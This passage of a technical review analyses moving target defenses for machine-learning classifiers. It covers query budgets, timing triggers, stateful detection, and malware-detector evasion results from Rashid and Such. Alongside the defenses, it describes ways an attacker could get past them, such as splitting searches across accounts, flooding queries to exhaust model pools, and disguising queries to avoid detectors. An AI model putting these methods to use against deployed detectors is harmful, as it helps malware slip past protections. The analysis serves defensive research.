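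Version 2.0 is still a hybrid defense because its detector always gives the same input the same distance. Amich and colleagues report the same 87 and 21 percent for old examples on new pools. Better routing makes an attack less likely to succeed, but there is no sign in those figures that it makes a successful example stop working sooner.

The routing also gives an attacker a new target. In the CIFAR-10 tests, only one of the ten students lacked adversarial training, and that student alone classified any altered image below the threshold. The renewal step replaces the students but not the detector, so what an attacker learns about the detector could stay useful from one pool to the next. The white-box attacks again used only the base model, and none tried to keep the altered images below the threshold.

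### DeepMTD: voting among copies

Song, Yan and Tan (2019) proposed a similar defense two years before Morphence, in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*. They first called it fMTD and later developed it into DeepMTD. They designed it for systems such as driver assistance, where a manufacturer installs the same network in every car and an attacker can extract it from any of them.

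Under their design, each car makes its own altered copies of the factory model, called forks, by adding random noise to the weights and retraining locally. The forks therefore differ between cars as well as over time, so an example that works on one car may fail on another. The attacker may know the factory model, the training data and the whole procedure, but not the random numbers. Because the forks still resemble the factory model, Song and colleagues call them only a "quasi-secret".

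DeepMTD runs up to 20 forks on each image and returns the majority answer, so one overconfident fork cannot decide the result. Disagreement among the forks also raises an alarm, and the system can then ask a person to classify the image. In a preliminary test with 20 networks trained from scratch, the networks disagreed on 51 percent of the adversarial examples. When they all agreed, they were right 99.5 percent of the time, so the attacks that raised no alarm were mostly harmless. When any disagreement counted as an alarm, more than a fifth of ordinary CIFAR-10 images also triggered one.

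With enough noise in the weights, the forks' majority answer was right for 98 percent of the adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, again using a C&W attack on the base model. Results for MNIST were worse. Replacing the forks with networks trained from scratch raised the share of correct answers there to nearly 100 percent, but training took up to four times as long. Song and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that adversarial examples transfer less well to networks trained independently of the base model. The MNIST result supports the same explanation for Morphence's renewal results.

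MNIST was the hardest dataset for DeepMTD but the easier of the two for Morphence, so the dataset alone does not determine how well examples transfer. The size of the alterations also matters, and in the DeepMTD tests they were nearly five times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, measured by Euclidean distance.

The system makes new forks when it is idle, for instance while an electric car charges overnight. A new fork can replace the oldest one, so the defense changes gradually. If an example fools 14 of 20 forks into the same wrong answer, replacing one fork still leaves at least 13 votes for that answer. The system would have to replace at least four fooled forks with resistant ones before the wrong answer lost its majority.

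A faster version of DeepMTD can give different answers to the same input within an interval. It picks three forks at random and consults more only if they disagree too much. Suppose an example fools eight of the 20 forks into giving the same wrong answer, and the other 12 are right. A full vote always rejects the example. If the system stops as soon as more than half of the consulted forks agree, the example succeeds whenever at least two of the first three are among the eight, which happens about 34 percent of the time. This version therefore counts as dynamic with a trigger, and an attacker can gain by submitting the same example again.

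### MorphStrata: where to put the noise

More recent work has looked for better ways to make the copies differ. *MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it matters which weights receive the noise, using transformers that forecast weather and electricity use. Transformers are networks with several distinct components, and MorphStrata adds noise to only one kind of component in each student, such as the attention layers, which relate different points in a series to one another.

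MorphStrata borrows from Morphence, but it is a dynamic defense rather than a hybrid one. It never replaces its pool, and it answers each query by averaging the forecasts of several randomly drawn students. The experiments therefore compare ways of making a pool and do not test the effect of replacing it.

The table shows typical forecasting errors under the largest attacks in two of the datasets, so lower is better. The BIM attack repeats FGSM in small steps.

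| Data and attack | Undefended model | Noise in all weights | Noise in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy, FGSM | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| Household energy, BIM | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Weather, FGSM | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |
| Weather, BIM | 0.434 | 0.143 | 0.141 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues highlight a 98 percent reduction in error against BIM on the household energy data. Adding noise to all the weights works almost exactly as well, so the choice of component accounts for very little of the reduction. Against FGSM on the weather data, MorphStrata had nearly twice the error of the undefended model. The researchers suggest that weather follows long, regular patterns and that noise concentrated in one component can disrupt what a network has learned about them.

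Even the large reductions may have little to do with having a pool. The researchers trained the students on adversarial examples from the same kind of attack they used in the test, but gave the undefended model only ordinary training. They did not compare the pool with one adversarially trained model on its own, which might have done nearly as well.

### Changing the base model too

Morphence and DeepMTD build each new pool of models from the same base model, which limits how much the pools can differ. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) adapted Morphence to a setting where the base model can also change.

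Power grid operators use meter readings to estimate the grid's state. An attacker who falsifies the readings has to keep them consistent with one another, or a conventional check will detect the falsification. Neural networks can learn to detect even consistent falsifications, so the attacker also has to adjust the readings to evade the neural network.

The operator can make both tasks harder by changing the grid. Suppose two parallel lines connect the same two points. In a simplified model, the power on each line is the difference in voltage angle divided by the line's reactance, which devices on the line can adjust. With reactances of 0.1 and 0.2, an attacker who wants to fake an extra angle difference of 0.01 adds 0.10 to the first line's reading and 0.05 to the second's. If the operator raises the second reactance to 0.25, the second addition would have to be 0.04, so the attacker's old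 figures are no longer consistent with each other.

In Chen and colleagues' defense, each such change to the grid settings also prompts the system to retrain the base model and make a new pool of student models from it. The students train on falsifications of different sizes, some also undergo adversarial training, and the pool decides by majority vote. The researchers expect a change every few hours to be enough, provided it comes before attackers can learn the current settings.

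The table shows simulation results for a small test grid. The cost is how much more the grid costs to run because the altered lines carry power less efficiently.

| Defense | Attacks detected | Added operating cost |
|---|---|---|
| New pool, six of ten students adversarially trained | 94.2% | None |
| Small grid change, conventional check | 9% | 0.1% |
| Large grid change, conventional check | Over 99% | 1.6% |
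| Small grid change, new base model and pool, one of ten students adversarially trained | Over 99% | 0.1% |

The small grid change did little by itself, but combined with new models it worked as well as the large change and had a sixteenth of the operating cost. The combination also detected over 99 percent of attacks on two larger test grids, compared with 72 and 92 percent for an ensemble like DeepMTD.

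The comparison again favors the moving defense. Chen and colleagues made the test attacks with the old base model and the old grid settings. For the static defenses, they assumed an attacker who keeps up with the current settings, and those defenses detected none of the attacks. The results support the idea that an attacker's knowledge becomes outdated faster when the underlying system changes than when the defense copies one base model. The results do not cover an attacker who studies the new pool while it is in use.

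## What triggers the change and whether an attacker can predict it

A hybrid defense is a fixed classifier between changes, so its trigger determines how many queries an attacker can send to the same models. The table compares five triggers, which a defender can combine.

| Trigger | Who controls it | What an attacker can learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query count | Everyone who sends queries | The budget | A search fits within the budget, or heavy traffic uses up the spare pools |
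| Clock | The defender | The schedule | A fast attacker finishes between two changes |
| Idle time | Anyone who can keep the system busy | When the system is usually quiet | Constant traffic postpones the change |
| Random moment | The defender | The average interval | Some intervals are long by chance |
| Detected attack | The defender, and anyone who can set off the alarm | Which queries cause a change | The detector misses attacks or reacts to harmless queries |

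### How small a query budget can be

Morphence replaces its pool after Q_max queries. A small budget leaves attackers less time, but the defender has to build pools as fast as the system uses them up. Amich and colleagues therefore keep a reserve of finished pools and require that it never run out while the next one is under construction:

K_t × Q_max × T_q > T_n.

K_t is the number of pools in reserve at time t, T_q is the time to answer one query, and T_n is the time to build one pool. The left side is how long the reserve will last.

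Suppose five pools are in reserve, each query takes 0.01 seconds, and a new pool takes an hour to build. The reserve lasts 0.05 × Q_max seconds, which must exceed 3,600, so Q_max must be above 72,000. Amich and colleagues recommend the smallest Q_max that meets this condition, so that the models change as often as possible.

The system can keep up that pace for about 84 minutes, when a pool expires and no replacement is ready. Each pool lasts about 12 minutes, so in the first hour the system uses five pools while a single builder finishes one. The formula reflects this only through K_t, which falls as the reserve shrinks. With one pool left, the formula requires a budget above 360,000.

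For continuous operation, each pool must last at least as long as it takes to build the next, so Q_max × T_q must be at least T_n. With one builder, this requires a budget of at least 360,000 queries. This condition is not in Amich and colleagues' paper, but it follows from comparing the rates at which the system uses and builds pools. A larger reserve can cover a temporary surge in traffic but does not lower the minimum budget needed in the long run. Building five pools at once would lower that minimum to 72,000.

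Both figures assume that queries arrive at a constant 100 a second. At ten a second, one builder could sustain a budget of 36,000 queries. At 100 a second, the budget of 1,000 in Amich and colleagues' tests would last ten seconds. The tests were too short to show whether the system could keep replacing pools that quickly.

### How many queries a search needs

These budgets are large compared with what most searches for an adversarial example use. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) measured two label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives typical figures for attacks on undefended image classifiers.

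| Search | Queries | Share of a 360,000-query budget |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, most defenses tested by Rashid and Such | Under 150 | Under 0.05% |
| Boundary attack, Chen and colleagues | 14,720 | 4% |
| HopSkipJump, Lee and colleagues | 20,000–24,000 | 6–7% |
| Boundary attack, Lee and colleagues | 30,000–35,000 | 8–10% |
| NES, Chen and colleagues | 325,200 | 90% |

NES needs so many queries because it estimates the model's scores from labels alone, by querying many slight variations of each image.

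An attacker who sent all the queries could finish any of these searches before the models changed. If other people's queries also count towards the budget, the attacker must supply the share of total traffic in the last column to finish within one interval. An attacker with 1 percent of the traffic gets 3,600 queries per pool, which is too few for the image searches in the table but more than enough for malware.

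An attack may still succeed even if the query budget triggers a pool change before the attacker finishes searching for an adversarial example. If the old and new pools share weaknesses, the unfinished search can give the attacker a good starting point against the new pool. In Morphence's CIFAR-10 test, 79 percent of finished adversarial examples still worked after the pool changed.

### Whose queries count

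A defender can count queries per account or across all accounts. Counting per account prevents other users' traffic from triggering a change, but an attacker can open more accounts. Fifteen accounts could split a search of 14,720 queries without any of them reaching 1,000. *MalProtect* (2023), a system that looks for attacks on malware detectors, pools the query history of all users for this reason.

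Counting all users' queries together removes the benefit of extra accounts but lets an attacker force changes. Suppose a service normally receives 50 queries a second and replaces each pool after 180,000 queries. Each pool then lasts an hour, which is also how long the next one takes to build. An attacker who doubles the traffic makes the system use two pools an hour while it builds only one, so a reserve of five pools runs out in about five hours. The defender must then either make users wait or keep an expired pool in service, which makes the classifier static again.

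The attacker sends 900,000 extra queries in those five hours. These would cost $1,350 at the 2019 price that Chen and colleagues quote for Google's image recognition service, $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The defender could protect the reserve by setting a minimum time between changes. But if that minimum were an hour, each pool would receive 360,000 queries under the same attack, twice the intended budget.

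Rashid and Such showed that an outsider can infer roughly when a hybrid defense changes its models. They recommend that user activity not be the only trigger for a change, and suggest adding an independent one such as time or randomness. They also advise defenders to assume that settings such as the query budget will leak.

### Clocks and idle time

Changing the models on a timer prevents users from triggering the change, but it doesn't limit how many queries they send between changes. In 2019, Google's service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, a search of 14,720 queries takes just over eight minutes, so an attacker could finish it long before an hourly change. To hold one account to 1,000 queries per pool, the defender would have to change the models every 33 seconds or lower the rate limit.

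DeepMTD's idle-time trigger suits a parked car better than an online malware detector, because an attacker can keep the detector busy. If "idle" means ten minutes without a query, 150 evenly spaced queries a day would be enough to keep the old models in service indefinitely.

Rashid and Such found that DeepMTD's answers barely varied in their malware tests, which they attribute to this trigger. Morphence avoids the problem by replacing pools while it continues to answer queries, which Amich and colleagues consider safer than waiting for an idle period.

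### Regular or random changes

Game theorists use games of timing to study whether changes should come at regular or random times. In a well-known example, *FlipIt* (2013) by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, an attacker and a defender compete for control of a shared resource. Either can take control at any moment, but each move lowers that player's score, and neither knows who has control until making a move.

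Suppose each player in such a game moves once every ten hours on average. If the defender moves exactly every ten hours and the attacker does not know the schedule, the attacker's move falls on average halfway between two of the defender's, so the attacker has control half the time. An attacker who learns the schedule can move just after the defender each time and have control almost all the time.

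If the defender instead moves at random, with the same chance of moving in every minute regardless of when it last moved, an attacker who moves every ten hours has control about 63 percent of the time. Knowing when the defender last moved doesn't help the attacker predict the next move. Random moves are therefore much better than regular ones if the attacker can learn the regular schedule, but worse if not.

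Unlike the attacker in FlipIt, someone attacking a classifier has to complete a search before gaining anything. *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adapts FlipIt so that each attack takes a random amount of time to succeed. The defender has to estimate that time to decide when and where to move, and finds out when an attack took place only after making the next move.

Regular changes have another advantage, because if the interval between them is shorter than the attacker's search, a change always interrupts the search. The table compares a fixed budget, which triggers a change after every 10,000 queries, with a random trigger, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing after each query. The attacker sends all the queries and starts just after a change under the fixed budget.

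| Length of the search | Finishes under the fixed budget | Finishes under the random trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries | Always | 90% |
| 5,000 queries | Always | 61% |
| 9,000 queries | Always | 41% |
| 15,000 queries | Never | 22% |

The random trigger makes the shorter searches less reliable but sometimes lets the longest one finish. An upper limit on the random budget prevents the longest search from finishing. If the system draws each budget uniformly between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, a search of 15,000 queries never finishes within one interval, and a search of 9,000 finishes 20 percent of the time. The average budget falls to 7,500, so the system uses a third more pools.

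Random timing hides only when the next change will come, not that one has happened.

### Detecting a search in progress

A detector could trigger the change when someone appears to be probing the models. Chen and colleagues proposed stateful detection, which keeps a history of queries and looks for suspicious patterns in it instead of judging each input alone. The usual pattern is a long series of very similar queries, because most attackers search by repeatedly making small changes to one input.

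Chen and colleagues' detector converts each image into 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar numbers to images that look alike. For every new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and clears the account's history. They chose the threshold so that about 0.1 percent of ordinary training images would cause an alarm.

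On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack set off an average of 288 alarms in 14,720 queries, and NES set off 6,377 in 325,200. Both averaged one alarm every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If every alarm replaced the pool, these attackers would get 51 queries per pool.

Attackers who know about the detector can disguise their queries. Chen and colleagues did this most effectively by training a second network to alter each image so that the queries looked less alike but kept the same label. The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time and set off an average of 97 alarms in 13,400 queries, or one every 138. That interval is still short compared with the length of an image search, but it is about as long as many of the malware searches.

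If the defender responds immediately, the attacker can tell which query caused the alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying an account's ban by a random number of queries, or until the account's query count reaches the next power of two. Under the second rule, an alarm at query 600 would lead to a ban at query 1,024. A defender could delay a model change in the same way, though in this example the attacker would get 424 more queries to the old models.

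The detector's history can also be limited either by time or by number of queries. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who uses one account and knows in advance which queries would cause an alarm. If the detector stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker must wait more than a year in total to avoid all 97 alarms. If it stores only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the suspicious ones by sending random images. This takes about 970,000 queries and costs around $1,500, compared with $20 for the attack without a detector.

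### Many accounts and harmless lookalikes

An attacker can also avoid a ban by opening new accounts. Unmodified attacks would need at least 200 accounts to get past Chen and colleagues' detector, which is an obstacle only if accounts are expensive. *Blacklight* (2020) also criticizes the detector for resetting after each alarm, because this leaves most of a persistent attacker's queries undetected. The Blacklight system instead reduces each query to a set of short fingerprints and compares them with those from all users' queries. *MalProtect* also avoids resets, by dropping only its oldest queries when it runs out of space.

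Comparing queries across all users makes harmless similarities more of a problem. Security cameras, for example, send many nearly identical images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing individual queries causes false alarms and lets attackers adjust their steps to stay just below the similarity threshold.

Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check. Their system groups similar queries, then tests whether the classifier's scores for one class depend on earlier scores. In an attacker's search, each query builds on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in ordinary camera images, although a gradual change such as fading daylight might produce one.

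They tested 100 sequences of each type, with 50 queries per sequence, on an ImageNet classifier. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged.

| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | One image with random noise | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, adjusted for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

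In longer streams that mixed attacks with harmless images, an average of 42 percent of the queries that the standard Blacklight flagged were harmless, compared with 6 percent for the new system. The new system identified an attack within about 45 queries on average. Lee and colleagues also tried attacks that add noise to make the queries look less similar. These attacks succeeded against Blacklight on 35 to 55 percent of 20 ImageNet photographs, but none succeeded against the new system's similarity check within 50,000 queries.

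### Using an alarm to change the models

According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), stateful defenses respond to an alarm by, for example, rejecting the query or banning the account. Amich and colleagues oppose refusing to answer users who seem suspicious, because query history is an unreliable sign of an attack and many legitimate users could lose service. Changing the models is less disruptive because a user who sets off a false alarm still gets an answer.

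But an alarm that replaces the whole pool is easy to abuse. With Chen and colleagues' detector, 51 similar queries would use up a pool that took an hour to build, and about 255 would use up a reserve of five. False alarms alone could also empty the reserve. At 100 queries a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means an alarm every ten seconds. If each pool takes an hour to build, the rate would have to be no higher than 1 in 360,000 for replacements to keep up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real services may need a rate below 0.1 percent.

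The defender could instead move only the suspicious account to other models that are already running. This does not use up any pools, but an attacker with enough accounts could eventually probe all of those models.

Rashid and Such recommend research on combining moving target defenses with stateful detection, because the defenses they tested could not detect attacks. The combination may need some adjustment, since Lee and colleagues' second check looks for a pattern in one classifier's scores, and that pattern could be hard to detect if a different model answered each query. The defender could solve this by calculating the scores for the check with one fixed model that never answers users.

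Even a good detector is not enough as the only trigger, because some attacks leave no series of similar queries for it to find. An attacker can make an adversarial example on a substitute model without querying the target, or submit unrelated images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes about 13 attempts with Chen and colleagues' classifier. A clock or a random trigger would still replace the models after such attacks.

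## Dynamic and hybrid defenses compared on malware detection

Most published tests compare one moving target defense with a few fixed models, on data that its designers chose. In a 2025 comparison, Rashid and Such tested four designs against the same attacks on malware detectors. MTDeep and StratDef are dynamic, while DeepMTD and Morphence are hybrid. The static baselines were two voting ensembles and one adversarially trained neural network.

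### The defenses, the files and the attackers

Rashid and Such kept the settings as close as they could to those in the original papers.

| Defense | Kind | Models | Setting that governs movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | Dynamic | 5 neural networks | Assumes that every query is hostile |
| StratDef | Dynamic | The best model from each of several families | Assumes a strong attacker and only hostile queries |
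| DeepMTD | Hybrid | 20 copies of one network | Makes new copies when idle |
| Morphence | Hybrid | 4 copies of one network, 3 of them adversarially trained | Replaces the pool after 1,000 queries |
| Majority vote, veto vote | Static | The same models as StratDef | None |
| Adversarially trained network | Static | 1 | None |

They used three collections of files, with equal numbers of benign and malicious files from each.

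| Dataset | Contents | Files per class | Features | Changes open to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Android apps | 5,560 | 58,975 | Adding and removing features |
| SLEIPNIR | Windows programs | 19,696 | 22,761 | Adding features only |
| AndroZoo | Android apps | 15,778 | 10,000 | Adding and removing features |

All four moving target defenses classified more than 90 percent of unaltered files correctly. The attacks started from about 230 malicious files per dataset.

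The attackers used either substitute attacks, which transfer from substitute models to the detector, or query attacks, which query the detector directly. Some attackers saw only the detector's outputs, while others also had its training data. None knew that the detector might change its models.

### How often altered malware got through

The table shows evasion rates, the share of altered files that the detector classified as benign. The averages cover many defenses, some of which did much better or worse.

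| Attack | Rate | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute models trained on the detector's answers | Average | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
| | Highest | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Direct queries, answers only | Average | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| | Highest | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Direct queries, with training data | Average | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |
| | Highest | 99% | 94% | 100% |

The evasion rates for substitute attacks and query attacks measure different things. For substitute attacks, Rashid and Such count only files that had already fooled the attacker's own models, a filter that query attacks don't have. If an attacker starts with 200 files, fools the substitutes with 50 of them, and gets 40 of those past the detector, the evasion rate is 80 percent, although only a fifth of the original files got through.

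When attackers had training data, the average for query attacks rose on DREBIN and SLEIPNIR but fell on AndroZoo. The drop may come from the averaging, because the figures for attackers with training data also include attacks with small query limits.

SLEIPNIR was the hardest dataset to attack through substitute models. Its format lets the attacker add features but not remove them, which limits the possible changes. This restriction gave much less protection against query attacks, which used only changes suited to malware from the start. The substitute attacks used methods designed for images, and Rashid and Such had to undo any changes the file format did not allow afterward.

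Query attacks evaded most defenses after an average of fewer than 100 queries on the two Android datasets and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR. These averages can only include attacks that succeeded. Rashid and Such attribute the low counts to the type of feature, because switching one from absent to present can change a detector's score substantially, whereas image attacks usually make many tiny changes.

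Substitute attacks also needed little information. On the Android datasets, an attacker who had seen the detector's outputs for just two files reached an evasion rate of about 40 percent, and with more outputs the rate rose above 90 percent. A substitute can learn almost nothing about a particular detector from two outputs, so weaknesses that malware detectors share must account for much of the early success.

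Against the defenses that moved more, substitutes trained on the detector's answers generally worked better than those trained on its training data. Rashid and Such suggest that the answers capture how the detector behaves in use. The attackers collected up to about 1,500 answers, more than Morphence's budget of 1,000, so some substitutes must have been trained on answers from two pools. Morphence's results fluctuated as the number of answers grew, but attackers could evade it even after exceeding the budget.

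No defense was best against every attack. StratDef was the strongest defense against substitute attacks overall, with an evasion rate below 1 percent on AndroZoo. On SLEIPNIR, the average evasion rate was about 1 percent for Morphence and 0 percent for veto voting. Query attacks evaded all three defenses on the same datasets. On DREBIN, StratDef and veto voting limited the query attack without training data to an evasion rate of about 20 percent, which implies that the other five defenses averaged more than 90 percent.

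### Two of the four defenses hardly moved

Rashid and Such submitted each input 100 times to see whether the output changed. MTDeep and DeepMTD behaved almost like static defenses. They also did poorly against every kind of attack, and were often no better than the single adversarially trained network.

Sengupta and colleagues designed MTDeep to mix its networks, but in the malware tests its optimizer always gave one network a probability of 1. This is the correct solution to its game whenever the attack that most reduces the best network's accuracy leaves the other networks no more accurate than the best one. Suppose that attack leaves the best network right 40 percent of the time and the other four right 25 to 40 percent of the time. An attacker who always uses it keeps any mixture's accuracy at or below 40 percent, so mixing cannot help. This is likely to happen when the networks belong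 to the same family and are trained on the same files.

A single network can also be the best choice when most queries are expected to be legitimate, but Rashid and Such configured the optimizer for only hostile queries, which rules out that explanation.

DeepMTD's problem was its idle-time trigger, since a test that sends queries continuously leaves no idle time.

This leaves one working example of each type, StratDef for dynamic defenses and Morphence for hybrid ones, so the comparison can't show which type is better in general. It does show that a defense designed to move may not do so, which would not be clear from its accuracy figures alone.

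### Repeat evasion, and why it misses hybrid defenses

An attack that succeeds once against a moving defense may fail when repeated. Rashid and Such tested this by submitting each adversarial example 100 times. The share of submissions that succeeded, called the repeat evasion rate, was 100 percent for every defense except StratDef.

| StratDef's repeat evasion rate | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
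|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute attack | 95% | 53% | 65.4% |
| Query attack | 100% | 53.9% | 53.5% |

Both rows are averages for attackers who saw only the detector's outputs. Giving the query attacker the training data changed the figures by less than half a percentage point. The 65.4 percent figure is probably based on few files, since substitute attacks rarely evaded StratDef on AndroZoo.

On SLEIPNIR, an altered file that had evaded StratDef once did so again only about half the time when the attacker resent it. The query attacker stops at the first "benign" answer, which may come from one lenient model that happened to receive that query.

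On DREBIN, drawing models at random added almost no protection against query attacks. Every file that evaded detection did so all 100 times, so the drawn models must all have classified it as benign. The attack still failed on about 80 percent of files, but because of the models themselves rather than the random draw.

StratDef's predictions for ordinary files varied by 5.7 percent on DREBIN and only 2.7 percent on SLEIPNIR, even though it disrupted repeated attacks far more on SLEIPNIR. Variation on ordinary files is therefore a poor guide to what happens to altered ones.

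Morphence's figure of 100 percent should be read differently, because the measure could hardly have detected the effect of changing pools. Morphence changes its pool after 1,000 queries, so most runs of 100 repeats fall between changes. If the runs follow one another without a break, about one in ten contains a change. Even if every new pool rejected every old example, the change would come halfway through an affected run on average, so that file would succeed about 50 times out of 100, and the overall average would still be 95 percent.

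A perfect hybrid defense would therefore look almost the same as a static one. DeepMTD would too, because 100 consecutive submissions keep the system busy and prevent the change they are meant to detect. Rashid and Such attribute the 100 percent rates partly to how each defense makes its predictions, but the size of the test matters just as much.

One suitable way to test a hybrid defense is to resubmit an old adversarial example after each of several changes to the defense. Amich and Eshete did this for Morphence on images, where new pools stopped most old examples on MNIST but only about a fifth on CIFAR-10. The malware comparison includes only one similar result. Rashid and Such sent a single file to Morphence 10,000 times, enough to use up about ten pools. Morphence's answer differed from its usual one between roughly 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000, so about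 seven of the ten pools seem to have given the same answer. One file is not enough to estimate how long malware that evades Morphence keeps evading it.

The budget also matters for the query attacks. A search of 100 to 150 queries that starts at a random point in the interval has only a 10 to 15 percent chance of being interrupted by a replacement. To interrupt most of these searches, the budget would have to be about a tenth of the tested value. Morphence did slightly better than the other moving target defenses against query attacks, especially when the attacker could send few queries. Replacement cannot explain much of this advantage, because the advantage appears before most replacements happen.

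### False alarms

A detector can resist evasion simply by calling more files malicious, but one that flags every file is useless, even though its evasion rate is zero. To check for this, Rashid and Such tested each defense on a series of mixtures of more than 1,000 files. The share of adversarial examples ranged from 10 to 90 percent, and the rest were benign files and ordinary malware in equal numbers. In every mixture, veto voting and Morphence had higher false positive rates than most of the other defenses, meaning they flagged a larger share of the benign files. StratDef offered a better balance between resisting evasion and avoiding false positives.

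Veto voting raises false alarms because one mistaken vote is enough to flag a benign file. Suppose five models each flag 3 percent of benign files, and their mistakes are independent. The veto then flags 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent, of benign files. The same rule makes evasion harder, because an altered malicious file has to fool every model at once.

In the earlier StratDef experiments, Rashid and Such measured a false positive rate for veto voting as high as 25 percent on DREBIN. Because most files that people scan are harmless, most alarms at that rate would be false. For example, if 100 of 10,000 files are malicious and the detector catches all of them, it also raises 2,475 false alarms, which is 96 percent of all its alarms.

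The false positives make the evasion rates harder to compare. Morphence's evasion rate on SLEIPNIR is only about 1 percent, but this may be partly because it flags more files overall, including benign ones. Biggio and colleagues avoided this problem in their PDF tests by first setting every classifier to the same false positive rate. Rashid and Such did not, and the ranking of their defenses might change if they did.

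### Better models or more movement?

Rashid and Such attribute the better results of StratDef and Morphence to more movement and more diverse models. They recommend building pools from different model families, such as random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, so that fewer adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. They also found that more models did not reliably make a defense more robust, as DeepMTD with 20 models did worse than Morphence with four.

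The advice makes sense, but the comparison does not separate the two causes. StratDef differs from MTDeep in its model families, its use of adversarial training and how it chooses probabilities, as well as in how much it moves. Diversity is also an odd explanation for Morphence, whose four models all come from one base model.

Rashid and Such tested diversity more directly in the StratDef paper. Pools with the best model from each family did only marginally better than pools of the highest-scoring models overall. The probabilities of selecting each model mattered more, and equal probabilities gave the worst results.

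Other results in that paper suggest that much of StratDef's strength comes from its individual models. The table shows accuracy on DREBIN when every file was an adversarial example from the strongest attacker.

| Defense | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 7% |
| Majority vote among StratDef's models | At most 30% |
| Heavily adversarially trained single models | Over 50% |
| Best version of StratDef | 52.6% |

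Good single models did about as well as StratDef. Majority voting did much worse with the same candidate models, probably because weak models could outvote strong ones. StratDef can give a weak model zero probability of being selected. Against the strong attacker, the versions of StratDef that solve a game used at most 30 percent of the models in their pools.

Some versions of StratDef were also close to static. In one example from the paper, for DREBIN and the strongest attacker, an adversarially trained decision tree receives 98.6 percent of the queries and a second tree receives the rest. The comparison used a different version of StratDef, so its probabilities may have differed, but a split this uneven would explain repeat evasion rates of 95 to 100 percent on DREBIN.

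The paper describes a trade-off between robustness and the number of models. An attacker can more easily work out what the system is doing when it uses few models, but a query is more likely to reach a weak model when it uses many. Adding a model from another family therefore helps only if that model is reasonably robust.

StratDef may also have had an advantage in the comparison. When Rashid and Such built it, they tested candidate models against 11 kinds of attack, including all five that they later ran on the substitute models. So they chose StratDef's models partly for their resistance to the same methods, although the files and the attackers' substitutes could differ. StratDef's design took less account of the query attacks, which succeeded more often. A test with attacks that none of the designers had used would rank the defenses more fairly.

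### Checking that a defense moves

Rashid and Such's most practical recommendation is that developers test whether a defense moves in use and redesign it if it does not. Their results suggest how to make that test informative.

A check of a defense's movement should include altered files as well as ordinary ones, because a developer who checked StratDef only on ordinary Windows files would have underestimated its movement.

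A test of a hybrid defense also has to last through several model changes. A developer could record how the defense classifies a fixed set of altered files at intervals over several days of normal traffic. If the trigger fires but the classifications stay the same, the new models share the old ones' weaknesses. If the trigger never fires, the problem is the schedule.

Variation in a pool's answers is useful only when it comes from rejecting malicious files. A pool's answers could change often because one of its models is poor, and the pool could still miss more malware than a good fixed detector. The developer should therefore compare the pool with its best single model at the same false alarm rate.

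### Adding a monitor

In an earlier study, Rashid and Such measured what stateful detection can add to such defenses. Their monitor, *MalProtect*, compares each new query with up to 10,000 earlier ones and checks for several signs of an attack. One is an unusually large number of features shared with an earlier file, since altered malware has to keep the parts that make it work. If the monitor flags a likely attack, the system returns "malware" without running the detector.

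The researchers placed the monitor in front of six detectors, including Morphence and StratDef, and attacked them using direct queries and knowledge of the training data. The table shows the peak of the evasion rate averaged over the six detectors.

| Dataset | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 91% | 6% | 2 |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 5% | 6 |
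| AndroZoo | 84% | 13% | 6 |

The monitor reduced evasion far more than movement did in any of the moving designs. It also detected attacks within a few queries, long before they could use up Morphence's query budget. In a separate test with the adversarially trained network as the detector, the monitor kept the false alarm rate close to the network's own.

These results may overstate how well the monitor works, because its designers trained it on simulated attacks that may have resembled the ones in the test. They also tested an attacker who knew exactly how the monitor worked and removed some features at every step to look less suspicious, but this attacker did little better. A different strategy might have worked. The experiment also doesn't show whether the moving defenses behind the monitor added any protection that a good fixed model would not have.

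### How far the results carry

In all these experiments, the attackers altered lists of features rather than working programs. Rashid and Such reversed changes that would break a file, such as removing a permission that an Android app requests, but they did not rebuild and run the altered programs. *MalProtect* cites earlier work in which more than 60 percent of files made under similar rules ran as expected in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If only 60 percent of the files that evaded detection in the DREBIN query attack still worked, the average evasion rate would fall from 72 to 43 percent.

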